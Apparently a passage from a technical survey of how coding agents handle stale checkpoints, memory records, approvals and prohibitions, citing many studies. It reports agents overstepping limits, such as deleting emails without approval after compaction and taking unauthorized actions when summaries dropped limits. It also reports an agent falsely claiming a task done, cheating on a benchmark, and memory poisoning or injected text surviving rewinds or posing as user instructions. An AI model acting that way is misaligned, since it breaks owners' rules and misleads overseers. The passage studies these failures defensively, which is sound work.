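In Zhang and Liu's example, an agent is editing a document and has an approved version saved as checkpoint A. The agent then tries another edit and saves checkpoint B, which fails a required check. When a later tool call crashes, a harness that always restores the latest checkpoint will go back to B. The harness can compare hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, to confirm that the restored file is identical to the saved one, but this doesn't show that the agent should have resumed from B.

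If $B_t$ is the set of saved states at the time of the failure, the newest saved state and the newest one that is fit for reuse are

$$s_t=\max B_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_t=\max\{b\in B_t : b \text{ is supported by current evidence and rules}\}$$

In the example, $s_t$ is B and $\ell_t$ is A. A's approval may also expire, so a harness has to determine $\ell_t$ at the time of the failure rather than rely on a label assigned when the agent saved the checkpoint.

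Zhang and Liu tested 24 such cases, 4 with scripted content and 20 with documents written by a model. Restoring the latest checkpoint always brought back B, while their rule selected A. Both methods restored the selected file exactly, and in all 24 cases the agent's final document passed the check. So neither an exact restore nor a passing document showed whether the agent had started from a version the rules excluded.

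The argument has limits, because Zhang and Liu made B the wrong choice by design and starting from it still did no visible harm. The choice matters in practice when the final check covers less than the check B failed. Suppose the shop's agent breaks partial refunds and saves a checkpoint, and a test then catches the fault. If the agent resumes from that checkpoint and the final check covers only full refunds, the fault stays in the code.

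A good checkpoint may not be enough for the agent to continue. The document in checkpoint A may be fine, but if the failed tool call might already have sent a payment, the agent shouldn't retry it. In another 36 runs, a controller had to decide whether to continue or stop, based on the evidence available at the time of the failure. It followed the supplied rules every time, including in the 24 runs where they required it to stop. The experiment didn't test how to write good rules, which is the harder problem.

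### Checking at the moment of use

Even a correct decision to resume can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* that a component has to check a saved state or an approval at the moment it uses it. An earlier component may have correctly recorded a cancellation, a rewind or an approval, but that record doesn't include what has changed since.

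Their example closest to everyday coding involves two sessions that share a file. The first reads the file and proposes a change, which waits for approval. Meanwhile, the second gets approval for its own change and saves it. When somebody approves the first change, the program that carries it out checks the user, the path, the type of operation and the permission, but not whether the file has changed. In the one live run that reached this situation, the program overwrote the second session's work.

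The fix is to store the file's revision with the approval and compare it with the current revision before writing. In 300 constructed cases, this blocked all 160 outdated changes and still applied all 140 valid ones. Without the comparison, all 160 outdated changes overwrote newer work. Making approvals expire after a fixed time wouldn't work as well, because a short limit would reject careful reviews and a long one would miss edits made before the approval expired.

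Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in vLLM, a program that runs language models for many customers at once. To save time, vLLM can reuse stored results from text it has already processed. When loading stopped halfway, vLLM's index still listed all the results as available. The next customer's request used the incomplete data, and in all 10 runs the model wrote a tool call naming the wrong customer, though the experiment didn't execute the calls. The repair removed the index entries for results that hadn't loaded and corrected the position where the model resumed. Either change alone left a fault, but with both, all 10 calls named the right customer.

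Rewinding a conversation can also leave copies of the removed turns in long-term memory. In Google ADK, the session hid the removed turns after a rewind, but the component that saved conversations to long-term memory still read the full log and exported removed turns in 6 of 9 test histories. Exporting only the turns that remained after the rewind prevented this in all nine. It didn't delete earlier exports, so a planted instruction that had already reached long-term memory would stay there after a rewind.

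Cline's restore function behaved correctly in all five tests these researchers ran. This is consistent with *Safe to Resume?*, because Cline restores what the user selects, and the danger comes from restoring only the files or only the history.

If the shop's harness compares revisions and then writes the file as a separate operation, a colleague could save a change in between, and the harness would overwrite it. The comparison and the write have to be one atomic step, like claiming a task in Beads.

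## How can an agent check and repair a record before acting on it?

A harness can catch an outdated approval by comparing two revision numbers, but most entries in a progress or memory file have no revision number. Rechecking all of them would defeat the purpose of keeping notes, so an agent needs a way to find and check only the entries its next action depends on.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks and repairs an agent's record just before the agent changes something outside its own planning. The researchers first looked for agents acting on outdated facts in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents. A model identified 60 possible cases in which an agent relied on an earlier fact despite evidence that it no longer applied, leading to a failed task, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. After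 a check of the cited messages and their order, 40 cases remained. The researchers call these cases candidates because the annotations came from a model and most of the sessions came from one family of agents.

### From an action back to its record

StateWise describes each stored record as

$$r=(k,v,\tau,\sigma,\pi)$$

The key $k$ names the fact and $v$ is its value. The other fields give the time and freshness of the record ($\tau$), the scope in which it applies ($\sigma$), and its provenance and authority ($\pi$).

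In the main example, an agent's memory contains the key `branch_is_protected` with the value `false`. The value is out of date, because the branch is now protected, which means that the project restricts how anyone may change it. Relying on the old value, the agent proposes a force push, which replaces the branch's history on the server and can erase other people's commits. StateWise then takes these steps:

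1. **Attribution.** It collects the records connected to the proposed action and changes or removes one at a time, leaving everything else the same. If the agent stops proposing a force push once `branch_is_protected` is `true`, the action depends on that record. StateWise also confirms that the record is about this branch and not a similarly named one.
2. **Resolution.** It looks at the record's age, source and scope, and at any conflicting evidence. If that doesn't settle the matter, it reads the branch's current settings without changing them. For something only the developer can know, such as a preference, it asks her a specific question.
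3. **Repair.** It changes the stored value to `true` for this branch only, and keeps the old value along with the evidence for the correction.
4. **New plan.** The agent plans again from the corrected memory and proposes a pull request.
5. **Final check.** StateWise compares the new proposal with the corrected records, the safety rules and the agent's permissions. If a record that the action needs is still unresolved, it stops the agent.

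The test in step 1 has a simple formal version. Let $P$ be the planner, $T$ the task, $S$ the retrieved records and $a=P(T,S)$ the proposed action. If $I_r(S)$ is the same set of records with only $r$ changed or removed, then

$$r \text{ is decision-critical} \iff P(T,I_r(S))\neq a$$

A decision-critical record may still be correct. A model can also propose different actions from identical input, so one changed proposal could be due to chance. When the test is inconclusive and the action has serious consequences, StateWise still checks the record if it is strongly linked to the action.

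To attribute a failure to stored state, the researchers require three conditions. Let $\hat r$ be the stored record and $r^*$ the version that is valid now, and let $\hat a$ and $a^*$ be the actions the agent proposes with each. The conditions are

$$D(\hat r,T)=1 \ \land\ \hat a\neq a^* \ \land\ J(o(\hat a))=0$$

The record must be defective ($D=1$), meaning either its value is wrong or it doesn't apply to this task. The valid version must lead to a different action, and the outcome $o(\hat a)$ must be incorrect or unsafe ($J=0$). The definition excludes mistakes the agent would also have made with the valid record, and defective records that did no harm.

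### The effect of one wrong record

Peng and colleagues tested StateWise on 150 coding tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. The agent had to carry out an operation in 125 of the tasks and should have stopped in the other 25. The correct and corrupted conditions differed in only one record.

| Condition | Correct outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
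| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but hardly helped the agent finish its tasks, because the agent still needed the missing information. Asking a person to approve each action prevented every unsafe action, but only 36.0% of tasks ended correctly, or 40.7% when the approval request explained the reason for the action. A developer who rejects a force push, for example, protects the branch but leaves the wrong value in the agent's memory.

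StateWise did better with a corrupted record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one. The counts imply that the ordinary agent with the correct record handled all 25 stopping tasks properly, so its 29 failures were all operations it should have completed. StateWise's extra checks and questions probably supplied other information that the ordinary agent lacked. If so, part of StateWise's advantage comes from that information and not from repairing the record. No unsafe actions occurred in 150 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

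When StateWise could identify a suspicious record but couldn't correct it, the agent did worse than it did with no help. In the ablations, 14.7% of tasks ended correctly without the resolution step and 16.7% without the repair step, compared with 38.7% for the agent alone. Neither ablated version completed any operations. The 16.7% is 25 of the 150 tasks, the same as the number in which stopping was right, so a checker that can't repair records seems only to refuse operations.

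Removing the link between each piece of evidence and the specific record it concerns lowered performance by 27.3 percentage points. Removing attribution lowered it by 53.3 points, but this also disabled the later interventions, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of attribution alone. Leaving out either the new plan or the final check lowered performance by only 2.7 points.

Correcting the stored record, and not just the current plan, can help an agent in later tasks. The clearest evidence comes from 32 sequences of four tasks, in which the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace after each task and kept only the agent's memory. StateWise could repair the corrupted record during the first task. Its agent then succeeded 92.7% of the time in the three later tasks, compared with 91.7% for an agent that had the correct record from the start and 1.0% for one that kept the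 corrupted record.

### Why a genuine record can be out of date

Tracking where each entry came from can also protect memory. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives each entry a cryptographic signature from its writer and adds it to a log that makes later tampering detectable. It also records which earlier entries influenced each new one.

If an agent reads a malicious web page and saves its own summary, a signature check alone would accept the summary because the agent did write it. MemLineage traces the summary back to the web page and blocks sensitive actions that rely on the summary, but still lets the agent read it. In scripted tests with three kinds of memory poisoning, MemLineage blocked all three, while a signature check alone blocked one.

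In the four-task sequences, however, an agent with MemLineage succeeded in only 1.0% of the later tasks, the same as with no protection. This doesn't mean MemLineage failed at the job Ouyang and Hou designed it for, because a note's provenance can be accurate even when its content is out of date. Suppose an agent looked up a branch's settings in March and correctly noted that the branch was unprotected, and the owner turned on protection in June. The note still has a valid signature, is unaltered and came from a reliable source, but its provenance doesn't include the June change.

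Provenance can still help by showing the agent where to check a record. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents use it. In the main scenario, an agent had to decide how a company should respond to a competitor's price cut. It inherited six notes, each linked to a source record, and could open two of those records. One note prohibited a targeted discount because an earlier discount of that kind had lost the company customers. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, and the agent could see that record by opening the note's source.

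Agents opened the source of the prohibition 20.1% of the time in the main experiment, and 66.9% of the time when the note didn't state a prohibition. After the company withdrew the prohibition, 77.3% of decisions still followed the old note. When the agent opened the right record itself, it made the right decision in all 32 cases, compared with 2 of 118 when it didn't. When the experiment used one of the two openings to deliver the right record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

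### Why a reminder to look did so little

Peng and colleagues compared StateWise with several simpler methods on a second set of 150 tasks. StateWise got 88.7% of them right. One simpler method, Live Refresh, told the agent to inspect the current workspace and refresh relevant information, but let it choose when and what to inspect. With Live Refresh, only 42.0% of the tasks ended correctly, and 15.3% involved an unsafe action.

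It is puzzling that this instruction worked so poorly when one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation nearly solved the problem in Xu and Wu's experiment.

A likely explanation is that Xu and Wu's agents had already read the contradicting evidence. They were adding features to small projects, so they would normally open the existing modules and see the current conventions. They still needed to know which source to follow, which the sentence specified. The agents with Live Refresh also had to work out which stored record to doubt and where to find the current fact. This is an inference from two separate experiments with different models and tasks.

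Nakayashiki's results support the part about finding the evidence. Dating each note's latest source record, to show agents which sources had changed, didn't measurably increase how often they opened the right record. A more specific instruction worked much better in a separate set of six notes, three of which stated limits. It told agents to prefer notes that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions". When agents could open two records, they then almost always opened the right one, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150.

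That instruction suited the scenario because the outdated note prohibited the most tempting option, though the instruction didn't identify which note was outdated. If the outdated note had been a harmless-looking description, the same instruction could have directed the agent away from it. Agents also needed the instruction less when they could open more sources. Without it, they opened the right one in 17.0% of cases when allowed two of the six, and in 88.7% when allowed four.

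But an agent can see current information and still fail. Live Refresh led the agent to inspect something in 105 tasks, but only 63 tasks overall ended correctly, so at least 42 failed after a refresh. The agent may have looked in the wrong place, or seen the right information and kept its plan anyway; the paper doesn't report which. In *Experience Rot*, agents often repeated an old call even though the new field name was visible in the tool definition.

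Showing an agent current evidence can also help without a rule about which source takes precedence. Jarmak cites an experiment on 17 examples in which the correct way to call a Python function had changed. Given only the old code, one model wrote incompatible code in 15 examples and another in 13. Providing the current code as well lowered the rate of incompatible code by 47 to 65 percentage points. A changed function is an unusually clear case, though, because the old way of calling it no longer matches the current code.

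The explanation therefore seems to hold in a weaker form, in which an agent needs both the current evidence in its context and a reason to prefer it to the old record. Nakayashiki's archive supplied both, because the newer record explicitly withdrew the older one. Neither study tested this directly, which would require repeating the Live Refresh tasks with the current facts already in context, with and without a sentence saying that they take precedence over the old record.

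### Cheaper checks

StateWise has to run the planner again for each record it tests, so a project may also want simpler checks. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes one that runs at the start of a session. Vasilopoulos used Claude Code to build a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of code and 34 documents describing its parts. The main problem with the documents was that they became outdated. In one case, an agent followed an old description of the combat system and calculated damage with obsolete code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

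Vasilopoulos's script compares recent commits with a list of which files belong to which document. If the code has changed but its document hasn't, the script adds a warning to the agent's context. The paper doesn't measure how well these warnings work. They supplement regular maintenance, which took one to two hours a week. The script would miss a change that leaves no commit, such as new branch settings on the server.

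Warnings based on whole files can produce many false alarms. In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) generated software projects with 96 behaviors each, then changed the reference code behind them. The changes affected about 17 behaviors, but a file-level check flagged about 88. EA-Graph instead stores a hash of the exact values and logic behind each claim. If a pricing file contains a standard rate and a VIP rate, changing the VIP rate casts doubt only on claims that use it. If the new rate isn't available, EA-Graph marks the claim as unprovable instead of making the agent guess.

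Hsu and colleagues gave agents these anchored claims, ordinary prose notes or no record, and asked which earlier claims still held. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with the anchored claims in all seven projects. Claude Sonnet 5 got perfect scores with them but often did without them too, so the benefit for the stronger model is unclear. The method depends on complete anchors. If the anchors for a claim about refunds omit a shared rounding function, a change to that function triggers no warning.

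With GitHub's memory for Copilot, an agent checks a stored fact just before using it. Each fact includes citations to lines of code, and GitHub prompts the agent to read those lines first and save a corrected version if they contradict the fact. GitHub (2026) planted false facts in test repositories and reports that agents consistently caught and corrected them, but gives no numbers. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory on and 83% with it off. That comparison measures the whole memory feature, so it doesn't show how much the citation check contributed. The check also can't determine whether personal preferences still apply. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide that.

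In *Handover*, Pandey offers a linter for handoff notes, a program that checks them automatically. Each note names the commit at which its claims were true and a command that verifies the work. The linter can measure how far the code has moved since that commit, run the command, and test individual claims with separate commands, all without a language model. Pandey had watched an agent audit a branch that was 288 commits behind the main version and report problems that developers had mostly fixed already. Measuring the branch's distance from the main version would have shown immediately that it was out of date.

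There is very little evidence that such notes help. In Pandey's first benchmark run, every agent avoided every planted mistake because comments in the code revealed the answers. After a correction, the proper note changed the outcome for one of three planted mistakes, with one trial per condition.

Age limits are even simpler. gzkit's *Agent Session Handoff Obligations* lets an agent resume directly from a note less than 24 hours old, requires caution with one up to 72 hours old, and requires a person to verify anything older. Many new commits or changed files can also move a note into a stricter category. Copilot deletes facts and preferences that have been unused for 28 days.

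A recent record can still be wrong, as *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* shows. A coding agent reached its turn limit after completing most of a checklist. It had committed nothing because its instructions prohibited committing code until the tests passed, and the harness deleted its working copy of the repository. When the developer resumed the task, the new run found an empty branch and a nearly finished checklist. It postponed one item, checked off the last one and reported success after seven turns.

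An age limit would not have flagged the checklist, and a drift detector would have found no new commits. The developer's main remedies were to commit unfinished work when a run fails and to make a resuming agent compare the checklist with the branch.

### Resuming the shop's payment job

These methods suggest a routine for the agent that reads "task 3 done, tests pass, start task 4" in its record. Nobody has tested the methods together.

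1. **Identify the code.** The agent notes the branch, the latest commit and any uncommitted changes. Jarmak points out that the commit alone doesn't describe a working copy that somebody has edited since. If the refund work isn't on this branch, the agent looks for it before doing anything else.
2. **Draft the next action without carrying it out.** From the progress file and the tracker, the agent would start rewriting the code that receives payment notifications.
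3. **Find the entries that matter.** For each relevant entry, the agent considers what it would do if that entry were false. This is a rough version of StateWise's attribution test, and it could produce the list below.
4. **Check those entries, starting with the cheapest check that could settle the question.**

| Entry | If it were false, the agent would first... | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
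| Task 3 is done | Finish the refund work | Search the refund code for calls to the old library | Partial refunds still use it |
| Tests pass | Fix the failing code | Run the refund tests and read what they cover | All 14 pass, but they test only full refunds |
| The payment company has the shop's new notification address | Register the address | Read the setting in the company's test account | The address is correct |
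| The product page shows prices in euros | Change nothing about task 4 | None for now | Unchecked |

A completion receipt would speed up the second check.

5. **Ask about what the code can't show.** Before changing the notification code, the agent asks the owner: "Will any existing orders keep using the old library after the switch?" Her answer determines whether the shop must continue to accept the old library's notifications. A general question such as "Is the plan still correct?" would be easier to answer without thinking.
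6. **Correct the record.** The agent reopens task 3 in the tracker, which makes task 4 wait again. In the progress file, it replaces the line with "full refunds use the new library; partial refunds still use the old one", and adds the commit, the date and the evidence. It keeps the old line as history and leaves the entry about card charges alone, because nothing it found casts doubt on that work.
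7. **Plan again.** The next action is now to move partial refunds to the new library and add a test for them. Before sending anything to the payment company, the agent also consults the ledger of outside actions, in case an earlier session has already sent it.

Even if the search in step 4 had found no calls to the old library, the agent would still have had to try a partial refund in the payment company's test account, because the code could have called the new library incorrectly or not handled partial refunds at all.

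### Where StateWise could fall short

Each controlled test of StateWise involved one defective record, but a long job can leave several copies of the same mistake. In the shop, the progress file and the tracker both wrongly show task 3 as finished. If StateWise changed only one of them, the agent might still propose task 4 because of the other. Neither record would then look decision-critical, even though the plan depended on the two together. StateWise might still check them because of their links to the action, but Peng and colleagues leave interacting records to future work.

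The tests used simulated developers. A real shop owner might be asleep when the question arrives, and StateWise would then stop a job that was supposed to run overnight. She might also misunderstand the question or answer incorrectly from memory, and StateWise would save her mistake as a confirmed correction.

StateWise also needs someone to declare, for each tool, which stored facts an action can depend on, where each fact applies and how to check it. With these declarations, it got 93.4% right on 106 tasks with repositories, operations or kinds of records that it hadn't encountered during development. Across four different planners, it got 80.0% to 94.4% right, though on only 20 tasks. But it can't look up a fact if nobody has given it a way to check that fact. If the payment company offers no way to read the notification address, StateWise would have to ask the owner or stop.

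## Which parts of the record should bind the agent?

Rechecking an entry is useful only if the agent may overrule it. In the online shop, the agent was right to overrule "task 3 done" once it found that partial refunds still used the old library. It would be wrong to overrule the owner's decision that refunds for orders from before the switch must keep using the old library, even if it finds no sign of that decision in the code. Both entries may be in the same file and look similar.

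### Two simple rules

One possible rule is to treat the task tracker as the single source of truth, and the best argument for it is coordination. If eight agents share a job and each decides for itself which tasks are open, two of them will eventually build the same feature, with no way to settle which should stop. With a tracker, they can settle it with one query. Some of the tracker's entries can hardly be wrong. Once Beads has assigned task 3 to an agent, the record itself is the assignment, so inspecting the code would add nothing. The same is true of the owner's priorities, if she sets them in the tracker.

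The opposite rule treats the repository as the truth and every note as advice. Copilot's memory comes close to this for facts about code. GitHub argues that relevant information is hard to find but easy to verify. A citation lets the agent check a note with a few quick reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. GitHub also filled the memory with an unusually high share of facts from abandoned branches, and Copilot's code reviews still improved slightly. Under this rule, a wrong note does little harm if the agent checks it and drops it if the code contradicts it.

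An agent could treat the tracker as always right or trust only the repository, but each rule fails on entries that the other handles well. If the tracker is always right and task 3 is marked closed before it is finished, the agent has to accept the entry and build task 4 on unfinished work. If only the repository counts, the agent can refute "the refund tests are in this folder" by looking, but it can't use the code to refute "the customer cancelled this feature" or "do not touch production". A half-built feature looks the same whether the customer still wants it or has cancelled it. An agent that may discount any note could discount a person's prohibition, and the incentive to do so is strongest when breaking the prohibition would be the quickest way to finish.

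### Prohibitions are easy to lose

After compaction, an agent can reread its code, but it may be unable to recover a rule that someone stated only in conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and listed 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The summaries that followed left out 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the statements about what not to do or touch.

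Agents also worked on tasks from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program. Its three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. Although the summarization prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules out of three, and the tenth was missing 1.93. Across models, the average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

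Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it doesn't need a prohibition to continue. Their results don't show that lost rules caused misconduct. On ProgramBench, the cheating they saw began before the first compaction, and for the SWE-chat sessions they measured only the summaries.

Two other experiments did measure what agents do after a rule is gone. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until the user approved. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Restating the rule in the user's next message lowered the rate from 30% to 13%, which is still poor for an action the user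 had expressly ruled out. The experiment used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-120b.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary simulated jobs, such as sorting a mailbox. In each job, a forbidden action was technically possible, but there was always a permitted way to finish. No run ended in an unauthorized effect when a summary kept the limits, but 87% did when it omitted them. This suggests that agents can't be relied on to infer a missing prohibition from the rest of the job. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often unauthorized effects occur in normal use.

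### Why a saved approval isn't a permission

Suppose the shop's progress file contains the entry "owner approved deleting the old keys". The entry may accurately record what she said on Monday, but it doesn't establish that the agent has permission to delete the keys on Thursday.

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, separates the two questions. Matoi is a system that decides when an agent can reuse an earlier analysis of what an action would do. In a simplified version of Wang's example, an agent wants to refund a customer $73. The job requested authority for refunds of up to $100, the operator granted it, and the current policy allows up to $80. If somebody changes the dashboard's color theme, the earlier analysis of the refund still applies. If somebody lowers the policy limit to $40, the analysis also still applies, because the refund would have the same effects as before, but the agent may no longer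 make it. For a new action at time $t$, the authority that remains is

$$\mathcal{B}_t = S \cap R_t \cap L$$

where $S$ is what the job requested, $L$ is what the earlier approval granted, and $R_t$ is what the rules allow now. A saved summary can preserve $S$ and $L$ at best. The agent or its harness has to look up $R_t$ when it acts.

Evidence and permission also differ when a change is reversed. If a setting changes and then returns to its old value, an analysis that depended only on that setting can become applicable again, but a withdrawn authorization, a spent budget or an approval the agent has already used isn't restored. Comparing the current state with the old one therefore can't show whether an approval still holds. Wang points to a lasting history or a generation number that only increases. If every withdrawal raises the number, an approval issued under an earlier number no longer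 matches, even if all the settings are back to their old values.

On Monday, the shop's owner might approve deleting the old library's keys. On Tuesday a customer complains, so she switches payments back to the old library and withdraws her approval. On Wednesday she tries the new library again. The code now matches Monday's, and the agent's list of what the old keys are used for may be correct again, but it still doesn't have permission to delete them. An agent that restarts from Monday's summary can't tell that the approval was withdrawn unless it asks her or checks a current record of permissions. Restoring a checkpoint can cause the same problem by bringing back a conversation from before she withdrew it.

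Matoi doesn't fully solve this, because in Wang's first prototype, restoring the matching state can make an outstanding approval usable again. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its tests used scripted tools rather than autonomous agents. It is more convincing as an analysis of what an approval covers than as evidence that the system works in practice. With identical inputs, reuse cut the total cost by only 3.5% in one implementation and 1.8% in the other.

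Claude Code already keeps some permissions apart from the agent's notes. According to Anthropic, a user's approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends, and a rule saved from a permission prompt covers only what was listed in the option the user chose. Anthropic also says that a project's settings files can't start a session in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions, or in the mode that bypasses most permission checks. So a contributor who can edit the repository can't use those files to put the agent in either mode.

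### Cancelled work that comes back

A stale commitment is an obligation that an agent still pursues after somebody has cancelled or completed it, or after the conditions behind it have changed. Ding and colleagues report that agent memory researchers mostly treat a list of commitments as something to recall, and rarely test whether a cancelled obligation stops influencing the agent's actions or whether an interrupted job resumes only if its conditions still hold. One exception they name is SagaLLM, a system that plans how to compensate for completed steps when a later one fails.

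Only 72 of the 435 works in their survey deal with authority, although the researchers searched specifically for work on such topics. They describe their counts as estimates rather than a complete tally. The few results they cite are discouraging. In a benchmark by Jung and others, which tests whether a change or deletion reaches the entries that depend on it, memory systems scored 3% and 1% on two of the three tasks.

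Suppose the shop's owner cancels the feature for refunds to gift cards after an agent has built half of it. If the agent deletes the task, the unfinished code remains, and the next agent may reasonably create the task again. The tracker should instead keep an entry recording who cancelled the feature, when, and what to do with the code.

Closing the task normally is risky too, because `bd ready` treats abandoned work as finished. If "announce gift-card refunds to customers" depended on the cancelled task, it would appear ready to start. The agent has to cancel each dependent task or change what it waits for.

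### A rule for each kind of entry

The following table is a synthesis. The sources in the last column support parts of each row, but none proposes the full scheme, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Entry | Who may write it | What can overrule it | When it lapses | If the agent can't confirm it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the code | Agents and contributors with write access | The current code or a test run | When the code it cites changes | Treat it as unknown and inspect the code | GitHub |
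| Completion claim | The worker proposes it; a separate check accepts it | A failed check or a changed requirement | When the relevant code or the definition of done changes | Keep the task open and run the check | Salas |
| Human decision or prohibition | The person responsible; an agent may quote it | That person, or somebody with authority over the matter | When that person withdraws it, or on a condition they set | Keep to it for now and ask | Ding and colleagues; Salle and colleagues |
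| Cancelled task | The person responsible, or an agent quoting them | A new decision to revive it | Never through age alone | Don't start or recreate the task; ask | Ding and colleagues |
| Another worker's claim on a task | The tracker, at the worker's request | The tracker or the person in charge | When the task closes or the claim's lease expires | Take other work | Beads; Marcus |
| Permission | The owner or an administrator, where the agent can't edit it | Current policy or a withdrawal | At the end of its stated term or on withdrawal | Don't act; request it again | Wang; Anthropic |
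| Effect already caused | The harness, from the outside service's reply | The service's own records | Never; a reversal is a new entry | Query the service before repeating the action, or ask a person | Wang; Wu and colleagues |

The rows for prohibitions and permissions handle doubt differently because wrongly obeying a prohibition usually just causes delay, while wrongly assuming a permission may lead the agent to delete something that nobody can restore. Obeying an unconfirmed prohibition isn't always safe, though, since an attacker could use one to keep the agent away from a file that needs a security review. The agent therefore has to ask about the prohibition as well as comply with it.

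The most recent instruction may not come from the person responsible for the decision. Ding and colleagues note that a collaborator may be allowed to edit shared information but not to expand what the agent may do for somebody else. In the shop, a developer can correct the entry about where the refund tests are, but a comment from that developer shouldn't release the agent from the owner's decision about old orders.

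### Instruction or data

A table like this has little effect if the harness delivers every entry in the same way. An agent is more likely to obey text that the harness loads as an instruction, including any errors or injections in it, as with the outdated files in Xu and Wu's projects. Text that arrives as data can do less harm, but the agent may never open it, or may read it without changing what it does.

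Loading a rule as an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents may overlook a written rule while generating code, or break it because they prioritize common code patterns or finishing the task quickly. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zhou and others in which agents usually violated a user's earlier correction even when they had recalled it.

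It therefore makes sense to separate the record into three channels:

- **Rules from people** go in a short file that only people may change. The harness loads it as an instruction and restores it word for word after each compaction.
- **Descriptions** go in files that agents may correct. The harness delivers them as data, with citations to the code.
- **Limits that must hold** go in the harness. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks the action it covers in every permission mode. ContextCov converts written rules into checks that run automatically.

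In the shop, the owner's decision about old orders belongs in the first channel, along with a test that enforces it. "The refund tests are in `tests/refunds`" belongs in the second. "Do not touch production" belongs in both the first and the third, so the agent knows the rule when it plans and can't break it by mistake. Withholding the production keys would be even safer, because an agent may find a command that the deny rule doesn't cover.

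*Governance Decay* (2026) kept rules out of the summary and restored them after compaction. This took only about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in its main tests, though the paper also reports cases where simple versions of the method still fail. Restoring the rules is a better use of tokens than a more strongly worded summarization prompt, since Salle and colleagues' agents lost many rules despite instructions to include them in the summary.

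Sorting the entries takes more work, because perhaps only the author of a line such as "use `print` for progress messages" knows whether it was a decision or a description. When Copilot asks for permission to save a memory, the prompt now shows whether the entry is a personal preference or a fact for the whole repository, according to GitHub (2026). A similar prompt could ask whether the entry is a standing rule.

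Questions like that interrupt people and can hold up an overnight job. Requiring approval for every action would be worse, since most of the StateWise tasks still ended incorrectly under it. It seems better to ask once, when someone creates a rule, and again only before actions that are hard to undo. Claude Code allows this, since its auto mode discourages routine questions but still stops for any action the user has put under an "ask" rule.

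Separate write permissions also cause delay. An agent that finds an outdated rule in the protected file can only propose a correction and wait for someone to accept it. If the owner rarely reviews proposals, agents will keep following the outdated rule. This delay is tolerable for a page of rules but not for hundreds of descriptions, which is another reason to keep the rules file short.

The separation can also fail during compaction, when a harness summarizes a conversation. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that some harnesses' summaries can make outside text look like the user's own instruction. The paper proposes a check that compares what the summary attributes to the user with the messages the user sent. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. A harness that stores people's rules separately and copies them exactly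 has less need to recover them from a summary.

### When should a note expire?

Most handoff notes are useful only until the next agent has finished the task. After that, a line such as "start task 4" is clutter, and a later agent could mistake it for a current instruction. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* advises developers to keep temporary task status out of persistent memory.

Deleting the note when the task ends saves tokens in every later session and removes one copy of any mistake. But the note may contain the only record of an owner's decision, a failed approach or a message already sent to the payment company. Before deleting it, the agent should move decisions to the rules file (with the owner's approval), outside actions to the ledger, and test results to the task's completion receipt. This adds a step to each task, and the agent may miss something. If the note was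 committed to git, a developer can still recover it, and later agents don't load it by default.

A fixed expiry limit suits some entries better than others. Copilot's limit of 28 days without use is reasonable for the location of a test folder, since an agent can find it again. The same limit would be bad for an instruction such as "never change the payment code during the December sales", which could go unused for eleven months and then become very important.

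Asking an agent to forget a memory may not delete it. With Copilot's cloud memory, the agent only votes the entry down, according to Microsoft. Somebody has to delete it in GitHub's settings to remove it permanently.

When a person records a decision, it is better to state the condition that ends it than to set an age limit. The shop's owner could write, "Refund old orders through the old library until the last of them is past its refund period." An agent can check that condition against the order database, and task 5 should wait until it is met.
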